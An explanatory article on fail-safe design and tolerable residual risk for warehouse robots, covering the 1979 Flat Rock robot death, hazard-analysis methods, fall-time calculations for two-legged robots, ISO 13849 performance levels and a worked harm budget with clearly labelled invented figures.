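# Fail-safe design for robots whose failures cannot be undone, and how much error deployers accept

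## What it means for a robot to fail safely

Fail-safe design means building a machine so that nobody is seriously harmed when something in it goes wrong. Railway and lift engineers practised it long before there were robots. It has become pressing for robots because many of them now work among people instead of inside safety cages. They carry bins through warehouses, walk on two legs, deliver parcels or drive passengers. A robot can pick up a box it drops, but some of the damage it can do is permanent, such as crushing a worker's hand so badly that the worker never uses it again.

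### A death at Ford, 1979

Robert Williams was a 25-year-old worker at Ford's casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* lists him as the first human to die by a robot. The plant kept its castings in a five-storey automated store, where one-ton carts on rubber wheels used mechanical arms to shelve and retrieve them. According to trial testimony in The Michigan Daily's *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), the system had been giving workers apparently wrong counts of the parts on its shelves, and somebody asked Williams to climb up and fetch parts. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), he entered the third level to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. The court dates the accident to 26 January 1979, but the newspapers give the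 25th. In an article that David Levine copied to an online discussion group, Tim Kiska of the Knight-Ridder News Service wrote that the robot kept working for about half an hour while Williams lay dead, until colleagues noticed that he was missing.

The order of events is fairly certain, but who was to blame is not. A jury ordered the manufacturer, a division of Litton, to pay the family $10 million, and Litton then settled for less without admitting negligence. Litton next tried to recover the money from Ford, alleging that Ford had promised to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout, which shuts the machine down while someone is inside, was on. In *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1989), the Michigan Supreme Court rejected Litton's claim on a point of law about who may pass damages on to whom. Neither appeal court had to decide whether the lockout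 was off, or why. The family's lawyers said the machine should have had devices to warn workers that it was running.

Two different things went wrong in that store. The miscount was a task error, in which the robot did its job wrongly and a recount could have put it right. The death was an irreversible failure, one whose harm no later action can undo. The record does not support treating the death as a worse case of the task error. The Supreme Court calls the machine "malfunctioning", but the malfunctions that witnesses and lawyers described were wrong counts and slow work, and none of them described the cart itself moving wrongly. The cart may well have been doing its ordinary job when the task error brought a man within its reach.

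*How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes two other early deaths that followed the same pattern. In 1981, Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, climbed over a safety fence to fix a robot arm, and the arm crushed him. In 1984, an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, and the back end of the robot caught him. A deployer (the company that puts robots to work and answers for their operation) that counts small errors only as lost time therefore overlooks the danger to workers who go near the robot to deal with them.

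### Fault, failure, hazard, harm

Safety engineers distinguish faults from failures. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines a fault as an "abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail", and *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) adopts this definition. A failure is the end of the intended behaviour once the fault takes effect. For example, if a frayed wire causes a motor to stop, the frayed wire is the fault and the motor stopping is the failure.

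The International Electrotechnical Commission's engineering vocabulary defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery safety, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, as quoted in Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022). Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

The hazard at Flat Rock was a one-ton cart moving where a person could stand, and it was present every working day, whether or not the counts were right. The fault, whatever it was, lay in another part of the system and produced a wrong count. An engineer who starts from broken parts and asks what each could lead to may therefore miss the accident. In the strict sense, a dangerous failure is one that removes a protection and so can lead to injury. A lockout that did not work when somebody relied on it would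 have been such a failure. Litton alleged that nobody had switched the lockout on, which is worse in one respect, because even a reliable lockout cannot protect a person who enters without using it.

### Fail-safe, fail-passive and fail-operational

A train's air brake is the textbook fail-safe device. Compressed air in a pipe along the whole train keeps the brakes off. If a hose bursts or the train comes apart, the pressure drops, and a valve on each wagon lets air from the wagon's own tank press the brakes on, stopping the train. The brakes need this stored air to stay on, and it leaks away in time, so crews set handbrakes on wagons they leave standing.

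A spring pushes the brake on a lift motor shut, and an electromagnet holds it open while the lift runs. If the current stops, the spring closes the brake and keeps it closed indefinitely. Such a machine is fail-passive, meaning it can reach and hold a safe state without power or computation. The passengers may be stuck between floors, but they are in no danger of falling.

An airliner with electronic flight controls has no safe state until it is on the ground, so its designers give it several flight computers. If one fails, the others keep flying the aircraft. This makes the flight control fail-operational, meaning that it can keep a needed function running after a fault. A two-legged robot falls over if it loses power, which makes it an awkward case between the lift and the airliner.

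All of these machines can fail: hoses burst, lifts lose power and computers crash. "Fail-safe" means that a failure causes no serious harm. It doesn't specify how often failures occur, so a fail-safe robot might stop ten times a day. Even specialists use the term inconsistently. Stolte and colleagues found that two authors, Möller and Hansson, use "fail-safe" for a system "designed not to fail" and "safe fail" for the usual meaning. "Fail-passive" also has more than one meaning. Some computer scientists apply it to a system whose output sticks, which is unsafe for a gripper that has closed on somebody's fingers.

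Stolte and colleagues make the vocabulary exact by tying every term to a particular combination of faults, which they call *f*. They then score the system's response, *o(f)*:

- *o(f)* = 1 if the system stays in a safe state and still performs its function;
- *o(f)* = 0 if it stays in a safe state but no longer performs its function;
- *o(f)* = −1 in all other cases.

In this scoring scheme, a safe state is one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. A system that scores 0 is fail-safe for a given combination of faults, and one that scores −1 is fail-unsafe. A system that scores 1 is fail-operational if it still performs at least as well as a fault-free system should, and "fail-degraded" if it performs worse, like a car that drives home at reduced speed. In ordinary usage, "fail-operational" can cover both.

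A part of a robot can be fail-safe without the whole machine being fail-safe. In one of their examples, two electric motors share the work of steering a car, and a faulty motor fails safely by dropping to zero torque. The steering is fail-operational only if the other motor can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if it can supply just enough to drive on safely. The label also means little without a list of the faults it covers. A system with only 20 distinct faults has 2^20 possible combinations, or just over a million, and a single combination that the designers have not covered is enough to invalidate a claim about the whole system. If a sales brochure calls a robot fail-safe without naming the faults, nobody can check the claim.

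### How irreversible, and for whom

Machine designers already classify injuries by whether they normally heal. The online summary *ISO 12100:2010* gives two grades of severity: slight ("normally reversible"), for bruises and minor cuts, and serious ("normally irreversible"), for amputation, permanent disability and death. The grade helps determine the performance level, a rating from a to e for how reliable a protective function must be.

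Two grades of injury, reversible and irreversible, are enough to choose a component, but injuries do not fall neatly into them. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identifies 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 from the reports that US employers must file after severe injuries. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures to legs and feet. These reports exclude minor injuries by design, so the figures cannot show what share of all robot accidents is serious. A broken foot usually mends, but in an older worker it may mend badly and end a working life, so the same accident can be reversible for one person and irreversible for another. Death is clearly irreversible, and US records include 41 robot-related deaths at work from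 1992 to 2017 (Layne, 2023, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*).

Irreversibility also depends on who bears the loss. ISO (2010) expressly excludes damage to property, domestic animals and the environment from ISO 12100, whereas *Health and safety keywords*, a glossary from IOSH, a professional body for safety practitioners, counts damage to property as harm. Both choices are defensible. If a robot walks off a loading dock and destroys a customer's parcel, the loss of the parcel is harm under the IOSH definition but outside the scope of ISO 12100. The deployer can replace a bottle of shampoo, but nobody can replace the only print of a photograph. The wrecked robot may be beyond repair too, but its owner can buy another and lose only the price.

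Money can replace a robot and most goods, but no sum could make up for the death of Robert Williams. A sensible ranking puts injury to people first and treats damage to robots and goods as a financial loss, except for the few goods that cannot be replaced. This ranking helps designers choose between losses, as they often can. For example, a robot that swerves to avoid a worker may destroy itself and its load, but that is better than injuring the worker.

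### When no part is broken

The definitions so far begin with a fault, but a learned controller can do harm without one. A learned controller is a control program trained from data, and nobody can fully specify its behaviour in advance. Suppose that it misclassifies a worker crouching in an aisle as a stack of bins and walks the robot into her. The camera and motors worked, the computer ran the program exactly, and an engineer who took the robot apart afterwards would find no faulty part.

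Stolte and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their scheme. They assume that the specification is sufficient and that a system without faults can always maintain a safe state, but the crouching worker is a case with no faults and a score of −1. The flaw in the training data or the network may count as a fault, but calling it one does not help much, because the method relies on engineers listing discrete faults and planning a response to each. Nobody can list in advance all the scenes that a trained network will misread. The car industry covers this problem in a separate standard, ISO 21448, which addresses the safety of the intended function rather than breakdowns.

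Robots without neural networks can have this problem too. Farrell, Luckcuck, Pullum and colleagues, in *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), list a system's inadequate model of its environment as a cause of failure alongside worn components, and a hand-written model can also be inadequate. Trained models are more opaque, however. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues report in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) that the assurance of autonomous systems remains unresolved, and that programs that reason with explicit symbols are often easier to inspect and verify, while machine learning typically scales better. A deployer who wants a robot to handle any bin in any light will probably choose the learned controller and give up some of the verification. Putting conventional safety functions around the controller can limit the damage, because the protection then need not depend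 on the controller being right. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, covers this arrangement.

### IEEE 7009-2024

The engineers' association IEEE opened a project in 2017 to write a standard for fail-safe design. The project request, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), argues that autonomous systems that keep operating after a malfunction can harm users, society and the environment, and that developers and operators need clear technical criteria for ending a failed operation safely. The cart that ran on for half an hour at Flat Rock is such a system. The applicants knew of no other standard with a similar scope and hoped to finish the draft by late 2019. IEEE (2024) published the standard in July 2024 as a baseline of methods and tools for designing fail-safe mechanisms, meant for developers, users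 and regulators.

Wallace, who chairs the working group, introduces the literature behind the standard in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. He describes the standard as a framework of requirements written by volunteers and free for anyone to read. The literature list has 505 entries, 70 of them empirical studies, and Wallace warns that a listed source did not necessarily shape the standard.

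Under the 2017 request, the standard was to include clear procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails, on a scale "from weak to strong". IEEE's published scope (2024) does not mention these procedures. The standard may still contain them, but a buyer should not assume that conformity comes with a grade. The scope also sets no acceptable failure rate, and it covers autonomous systems in general, so a warehouse operator has to work out the details. Since November 2024 the same group has been working on a companion standard, IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, about how to intervene when a system already in service behaves anomalously.

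### An example warehouse

A hypothetical warehouse has 50 two-legged robots, each weighing 70 kg and working 4,000 hours a year, for a total of 200,000 robot-hours. Each robot moves 100 totes (plastic carrying bins) an hour, so together they move 20 million a year. If they get 0.5% of these tasks wrong, they make 100,000 errors a year, or one per robot every two hours. Someone can fix nearly all of these errors by picking up a tote. But if one in a thousand brings a worker within reach of a moving robot, that happens 100 times a year.

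## Finding the failures that cannot be undone

To find out which of those encounters could cause permanent harm, a safety engineer first lists everything the robots do and where people are at the time. In the example warehouse, the robots carry totes, hand some of them to packers and walk to their chargers. They also jam, fall over and wait for repair. People cross the aisles, reach into totes, kneel to pick up what a robot has dropped and wipe dirty cameras. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) names crowded aisles and the handling of loads as the main risks of humanoids in warehouses.

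The engineer then lists what can go wrong in each activity. Accident records are of limited use here because most come from factories. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* covers 369 accidents that injured robot operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019, and 355 of them happened in manufacturing. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collects 126 events involving humanoids and sorts them into twelve kinds, including falls onto a person (18 events), crushing or pinching at a handover (12) and dropped objects (11). Half of the events come from online videos, so the counts don't show how often such events happen at work, but the twelve kinds make a useful checklist.

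The third step is to trace each event to its worst credible outcome, meaning the worst that could happen without a string of unlikely coincidences. A dropped tote usually makes a mess, but it could also land on a packer's foot or contain a battery that catches fire.

Finally, the engineer asks whether anything could still reverse the outcome, who would have to do it and how quickly. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, describes a hazard record with four entries: who or what the hazard affects, the conditions that trigger it, the signals that reveal it, and its severity or cost. For irreversible failures, the record needs a fifth entry, the last moment when somebody or something can still intervene.

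### Three ways to list what can go wrong

Engineers have several methods for the second step, and each has its own blind spots. Take a gripper that closes on a packer's hand.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the engineer lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effects up to the whole robot. For example, the force sensor in the gripper might stick at zero, so that the gripper keeps squeezing. FMEA works well for worn, loose and broken parts. But it usually covers one failure at a time, and Wen found that about 73% of the humanoid accidents involved at least two overlapping warning signs within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

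The scoring in FMEA can also give an irreversible failure a low priority. Many teams grade each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and then multiply the grades. In a made-up example, a crushed hand scores 10 × 1 × 2 = 20 and a mis-sorted tote scores 2 × 10 × 3 = 60. A team that works down the list from the highest score would fix the sorting first.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that the engineer wants to prevent. Leveson explains in *STPA Handbook* that it assumes accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components, even if none of them has failed. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) sets out the steps. The engineer defines the purpose of the analysis, diagrams who or what controls what, identifies the unsafe commands, and works out how each could come about. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography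 Support* (2026) lists the ways a command can be unsafe: it is given when it should not be, is missing when it is needed, comes too early or too late, lasts for the wrong length of time, or has the wrong content. In the gripper example, the gripper, the sensor and the packer's eyes all work, but the robot closes its fingers to get a better hold just as the packer, who thinks it has let go, reaches for the tote.

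Slides from INCOSE, the systems engineers' professional body, describe a more expensive failure, in which a spacecraft's software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The slides assign "unreliable but not unsafe" scenarios to FMEA and "unsafe but not unreliable" ones to STPA. That division is too neat, since an FMEA of a lift brake will also find unsafe failures. But STPA does find accidents that checking a list of parts cannot. Its weakness is that its diagram may be incomplete, as *Physical AI* warns. If the engineer leaves the night cleaner out of the diagram, the analysis will miss every hazard to that person.

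The third approach comes from ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for harm that occurs when nothing has broken down. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) defines its subject as hazards from "functional insufficiencies", meaning an inadequate specification or equipment that does not perform well enough. The engineer looks for conditions that expose such a weakness. In poor light, for example, a camera might not distinguish a grey glove from a grey tote. The search depends on someone thinking of each condition. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, but it applies only to road vehicles and leaves out faults that belong under ISO 26262. A warehouse engineer can therefore borrow the approach but cannot claim conformity.

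The line between a fault and poor performance is not always clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a cracked lens that lets in moisture, where the crack is a hardware fault and the condensation is an environmental one. An engineer who uses only one method may assume that someone else has dealt with the other part of the problem. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a component can have a low safety rating, because its breakdown needs no special safety measures, and still cause a hazard when it works as built.

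A robot with a learned controller needs all three methods. A team short of time would do best to start with STPA, because it works from the losses and so reaches the irreversible ones first. The team can then apply FMEA to the parts those losses depend on, and search for glare, gloves and shrink-wrap wherever the robot relies on a camera.

### A hazard table for the example warehouse

Car engineers grade a hazard by its severity, people's exposure to it, and its controllability, or how easily someone can still avoid the harm. The table below splits controllability into the time available and who can act. Its entries are invented for the example warehouse, except the two fall times, which follow from physics.

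| Event | Worst credible severity | Exposure | Time available | Who can act | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mis-sorted tote | Late or wrong delivery | Tens of thousands of times a year | Hours, until the lorry leaves | Packers and dispatch staff | Yes, for ordinary goods |
| Dropped tote | Broken foot | Thousands of times a year, rarely with a foot underneath | 0.45 seconds from a height of 1 metre | Nobody during the drop; staff afterwards | Usually for goods, not always for a foot |
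| Punctured lithium battery | Fire and toxic smoke, with deaths | A few times a year, but for everyone in the building | Seconds to hours | Staff, by isolating the tote or evacuating | Not for the battery; staff may still stop the fire spreading |
| Pinched hand | Amputation | At every handover and every jam that a worker clears | Tenths of a second | The gripper's own force limit | Yes for a bruise, no for a crushed hand |
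| Robot falling on a person | Death or permanent head injury | Whenever someone is closer than the robot's height | About 1.2 seconds | The robot's controller, perhaps the person | No |

The most common events are the easiest to fix. If the engineer combined the columns into a single score, the number of mis-sorted totes could outweigh the falls, so reversibility should keep its own column.

The contents of the tote matter as much as what the robot does to it. A mis-sorted box of insulin, for example, could leave a patient without medicine. Once a cell in the punctured battery starts to overheat and feed its own reaction, nobody can restore it, but staff may still have time to move the neighbouring totes and meet the more important deadline of getting people out.

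### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which no available action can prevent the harm. An engineer finds it by comparing the time left with the time needed. A rescue works only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(left).

If the harm would occur at time *T* and the quickest useful action takes *t*(act), the point of no return is at *T* − *t*(act). Detection and decision must both be finished by then.

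A falling robot shows how little time there can be. Treat it as an inverted pendulum, with all its mass at a height *h* of 0.9 metres above a fixed ankle and no motor resisting the fall. Gravity then tips it further at a rate that grows with the lean. For small angles, a robot that starts from rest at an angle *θ*₀ will after *t* seconds have reached

*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ cosh(*t*√(*g*/*h*)),

where *g* is 9.81 m/s² and cosh is the hyperbolic cosine, which soon grows almost exponentially. Here √(*g*/*h*) is 3.30 per second. To go from 2 to 60 degrees, the lean must grow thirtyfold, and cosh reaches 30 at 4.09, so the fall takes 4.09 / 3.30 = 1.24 seconds. By then the robot's head has come down to half its standing height, and its mass is moving at about 3 metres per second.

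The small-angle approximation works well even at 60 degrees; the exact pendulum equation gives 1.25 seconds. The assumptions about the robot affect the result more. If its mass is spread evenly from its feet to a height of 1.8 metres, the fall takes about 1.4 seconds. The original pendulum takes just under one second if it starts from a lean of 5 degrees instead of 2, and a shove would shorten the fall further.

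Measurements on real and simulated robots give times of the same order as the pendulum's. In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) pushed a simulated Digit, a two-legged robot 1.6 metres tall, while it stood still. Their program took an average of 0.42 seconds to predict a fall, and the fall came 1.17 seconds later, about 1.6 seconds after the push. On the real robot, the program predicted an average of 1.04 seconds between alarm and fall. Wen reports about 1.2 seconds in videos of humanoids losing their balance, but that is the time from the first foot slip to the loss of balance, not to impact, so the close match with the pendulum is partly luck.

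The robot has to act well before it hits anything. To catch itself, it must plant a foot at what engineers call the capture point. In the same linear model, the distance to this point is *hθ*₀e^(*t*√(*g*/*h*)), with *θ*₀ in radians. The distance starts at 3 centimetres and doubles every 0.21 seconds. If the robot's longest quick step is 60 centimetres and takes 0.4 seconds (both figures invented), the capture point moves out of reach after 0.9 seconds, so the step must begin within 0.5 seconds. If detection takes 0.42 seconds, as it did for the simulated Digit, less than a tenth of a second remains for the decision. A computer on the robot can decide that quickly, but a remote person cannot, because the alarm has to reach them, they have to look at the picture, understand it and choose a command, and the command has to travel back.

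A better recovery routine delays the point of no return. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) fixes one stopping routine and calls a robot's state "stoppable" if the routine will, with at least a chosen probability, bring the robot to a stable stance within a time limit without a fall or a forbidden collision. Stoppable states form the "safe-stoppable envelope". A robot outside it might still stop safely with another routine, so the envelope's edge is the point of no return for the fixed routine only. Even a fall that is certain may not injure the person, because she may step aside. The warehouse can't rely on that when she is kneeling with her back to the robot, so it has to keep people at a distance before any fall begins.

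### What hazard analyses tend to leave out

Analysts often overlook maintenance when they describe how a robot is used. Layne found maintenance mentioned in the records of 24 of the 41 robot-related deaths in the US. Seventeen of those records describe the work, and in 12 of the 17 somebody was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Maintenance appears in the records of 8 of the 19 deaths up to 2004 and 16 of the 22 after that. Part of the rise may come from better record-keeping, since the descriptions became much longer from 2011. In one case, a laser-guided forklift started up again and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. In the example warehouse, someone comes within reach of a robot 100 times a year to correct an error, so those occasions should have their own rows in the table.

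Another common mistake is to write "robot stops" in the last column and treat the hazard as closed. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that halting a balancing robot too sharply can tip it over, even with the power on. If the order to stop comes while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first. On their test robot, a small Unitree G1, the mechanical stop alone took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. They put the worst case for the whole chain, from light curtain to standstill, at about 1.1 seconds, although their figures add up to nearly 1.3 if the radio link takes as long as its timeout allows. Stopping the robot can therefore take as long as the pendulum's entire fall.

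Ding and colleagues also cut the robot's connection in four ways, three times each, and it came to a balanced standstill every time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a robot that toppled in one stop out of ten would still have more than a one-in-four chance of passing all twelve trials. Stopping can be dangerous for wheeled machines too. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) finds that when a remotely driven car brakes because it has lost its connection, there is a non-negligible chance that the car behind will run into it.

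Analysts also tend to assess the risk of one robot and multiply it by the size of the fleet. In June 2021 a worker was servicing an automated guided vehicle when a second one approached and broke his leg with its forks, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg*. An analysis of either vehicle alone could easily miss that accident.

Software makes the multiplication worse because every robot runs the same copy. Safety engineers already allow for shared causes inside a machine. In the calculation that Ding and colleagues use as a reference, they assume that one in ten failures of a duplicated part will disable both copies. For a programming error in 50 identical robots, the share that affects every copy is closer to 100%. If each robot falls once in 1,000 hours (an invented rate) and the falls are independent, the warehouse has 200 falls a year, one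 at a time. A faulty update that makes all the robots fall at once adds only 50 to the yearly total, but it endangers everyone near a robot at the same moment, and the staff who could lift one robot off a colleague cannot lift several. The table therefore needs rows for failures of the whole fleet, covering at least a bad update, a wrong map and the loss of the wireless network.

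## Setting the error rate that may remain

No protective measure will bring every row of that table down to zero, so someone has to choose a residual error rate, the rate of errors or failures that may remain after all the protective measures. The deployer should set separate limits for harm to people, measured in deaths and permanent injuries per worker per year, and for task errors, which can be measured in money alone. If the two were combined into a single total, as in a single hazard score, the many small errors could outweigh the few injuries.

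### How much risk is tolerable

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as unacceptable for all but exceptional groups of workers, whatever the benefits. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for everyone. People tolerate risks between these limits for the sake of the benefits, provided somebody assesses the risks properly, keeps them as low as reasonably practicable and reviews them periodically.

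The upper limits are generous. HSE derived them from the activities that are hardest to control, and most industries stay far below them. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died in an accident at work. A deployer whose robots killed 1 in 2,000 of its workers every year would be within the limit, with a death rate about ten times that of construction. HSE calls the figures guidelines and warns against using them as rigid benchmarks. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note that industry uses the document widely, and the title suggests that they disapprove of the results.

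The condition "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, matters more in practice than the limits. It goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. A mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and could refuse a precaution only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. In ordinary cases, inspectors compare the employer's precautions with established good practice, and an employer who wants to depart from it must show that the alternative works at least as well. Where a technology is too new to have its own good practice, as with two-legged robots, the employer follows existing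 practice where it applies and then weighs any further precaution on its merits.

Railways also require a new system to be no worse than the one it replaces. French engineers call this rule GAME, for *globalement au moins équivalent* ("overall at least equivalent"). In automated driving, the usual test is whether the machine does better than a human on balance. In 2017, a German government ethics commission held that the state should license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers.

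Both comparisons are easy to explain to the public, but they allow harm to move from one group to another. In an invented example, 100 people carry totes by hand and two of them suffer a permanent injury each year. Robots then take over the carrying, ten of the people stay on as packers, and one of those ten suffers a permanent injury each year. The number of injuries has halved, so the robots are better on balance, but each packer's risk has risen from 2% to 10% a year. Human performance is also an unreliable benchmark. It is therefore safer to start with a limit that applies to every individual, reduce the risk below it as far as is reasonably practicable, and use the comparison with people only as a check.

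A limit on the risk to each individual does not cover accidents that kill many people at once. For a major industrial site, HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE warns that this figure may not suit other kinds of risk, so a warehouse with lithium batteries and several hundred staff in one building has no established limit for its worst fire.

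### From tolerable risk to a performance level

A limit on deaths does not tell an engineer which sensor to buy. Machine builders rely on safety functions, each of which detects a hazard and brings the robot to a safe state, and they grade how reliably each function must work. ISO 13849 sets the grade with a risk graph, a decision tree that IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, explains in its handbook on the standard. The designer answers three questions:

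- Does the injury normally heal (S1), or is it normally irreversible or fatal (S2)?
- Are people in the danger zone seldom and briefly (F1), or often or for long periods (F2)? Going in more than once every 15 minutes counts as often, and more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time counts as long.
- Can a person avoid the harm under certain conditions (P1), or scarcely at all (P2)?

The lowest performance level (PL), PL a, applies when any injury would be slight, exposure is rare and short, and people may be able to avoid the hazard. Serious injury (S2) raises the level by two grades. Frequent or long exposure (F2) and little chance of avoiding the hazard (P2) each raise it by one, so the worst combination gives PL e. The designer may go down one grade if a hazardous event is unlikely, for example because comparable machines have a good accident record.

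IFA works through the example of a paper-cutting guillotine. The operator lines up the stack by hand under the blade all day. The blade can amputate fingers and drops too fast for anyone to dodge, so every safety function that guards against it needs PL e. The blade can also cut someone while at rest, but the designers link it to the clamping bar, which then covers it, so this hazard needs no safety function. Designing a hazard away like this is always preferable to guarding against it.

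Each grade corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The table also gives the matching safety integrity level (SIL) from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The last column applies the range to the example warehouse, assuming each of its 50 robots has one such function.

| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | Failures in the example warehouse (invented case) |
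|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none | 2 to 20 a year |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.6 to 2 a year |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 1 | one every 1.7 to 5 years |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 2 | one every 5 to 50 years |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 | one every 50 to 500 years |

A dangerous failure leads to an injury only if the hazard arises before anyone notices that the protection has failed. A low rate of dangerous failures is not enough to earn the grade. The designer must also take measures against software errors and, once the design reaches a certain complexity, against any single cause that could disable both halves of a duplicated circuit. For these shared causes, ISO 13849 lists countermeasures worth 100 points in total, and the design needs at least 65.

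IEC 61508 has a second scale for functions that have to act no more than once a year, which rates them by the probability that they fail when needed instead of by failures per hour. ISO 13849 has no such scale. It covers only functions that work continuously or on frequent demand, according to the European standards bodies (CEN-CENELEC, 2023).

### Why robots usually get PL d

ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, bases its PL d requirement on an older rule. Before performance levels existed, the benchmark for robots was Category 3, a structure in which no single fault disables the safety function. According to the trade magazine Manufacturing AUTOMATION, the standards committees converted this benchmark into a minimum of PL d with a Category 3 structure, or SIL 2 with tolerance of one hardware fault.

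The risk graph assigns PL d to two common arrangements. A large robot arm behind a fence can kill, and nobody inside the fence could dodge it, but people seldom go in (S2, F1, P2). A slow arm that shares a bench with a worker can injure her permanently and is beside her all day, but she usually has time to pull away (S2, F2, P1).

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 replaces the blanket rule with a default grade for each safety function, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The protective stop, which halts the robot when somebody crosses a light curtain, for example, keeps PL d, as does the function that limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second at reduced speed. The emergency stop, which people press when other protections have failed, needs only PL c, and robots too weak to do serious harm usually need only PL b. A designer may depart from a default after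 a fuller risk assessment. The list of required functions has grown from a few to more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The structural rule may be loosening too. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two of the automation company's safety specialists about the draft, reports that a design could do without duplicated hardware if its dangerous failure rate stayed below 4.43 per 10 million hours.

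In September 2026 the EU listed the new edition as a harmonised standard, so authorities presume that a robot built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. But ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) excludes hazards from the mobility of robots on moving platforms and from places open to the public. A separate standard for balancing robots is still in preparation, so makers of two-legged robots borrow PL d from machines bolted to the floor. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that Digit has a safety controller with functions at PL d. This grade applies only to those functions and doesn't measure how often Digit falls over.

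For the example warehouse, PL d may be too low. A packer works beside the robots all day and has 1.2 seconds to get out of the way if one falls. These conditions correspond to S2, F2 and P2, which lead to PL e. The deployer could argue for one level lower if comparable machines had a good accident record, but two-legged robots have hardly any record yet.

### The harm budget

The deployer can also work in the other direction, from a limit on deaths to a limit on falls. Suppose that the example warehouse decides that robot falls may expose no worker to a risk of death above 1 in 100,000 a year. The worker spends 2,000 hours a year beside one robot at a time. Suppose also that 5% of uncontrolled falls hit the worker and that 1% of hits kill. All these figures are invented. An uncontrolled fall then kills with a probability of 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, and the highest tolerable rate of falls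 *r* is

*r* = (1/100,000) / (2,000 hours × 0.05 × 0.01) = 1/100,000 per hour.

The warehouse can therefore accept at most one uncontrolled fall per 100,000 robot-hours, or two a year among its 50 robots. (The limits on falls and deaths are the same number only because the 2,000 hours and the 1 in 2,000 happen to cancel out.) The 200 falls a year in the earlier example of a faulty update would be 100 times the limit on falls.

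A limit of 1 in 100,000 is a hundredth of HSE's upper limit for workers, but it is well above the average British worker's risk of being killed at work. HSE (2026) reports 0.37 deaths per 100,000 workers in 2025/26, from accidents of every kind. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) places transport and storage in a group of sectors with about 1.5 to 2.5 times the average rate, or at most about 1 in 100,000. Robots that reached the limit through falls alone could therefore double a warehouse worker's risk of being killed at work. The limit is acceptable as a ceiling, but the deployer still has to reduce the risk below it wherever reasonably practicable.

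The budget also depends heavily on guesses about how many falls hit the worker and how many hits kill. If 20% of falls hit the worker because the aisles are narrow, and 5% of hits kill because the robot's head is hard and the worker is often kneeling, then one fall in 100 is fatal and the tolerable rate drops to one fall per 2 million robot-hours. The example warehouse could then accept one fall in ten years instead of two a year. Nobody has good figures for either percentage, so a careful deployer would use these pessimistic values until experience justifies lower ones.

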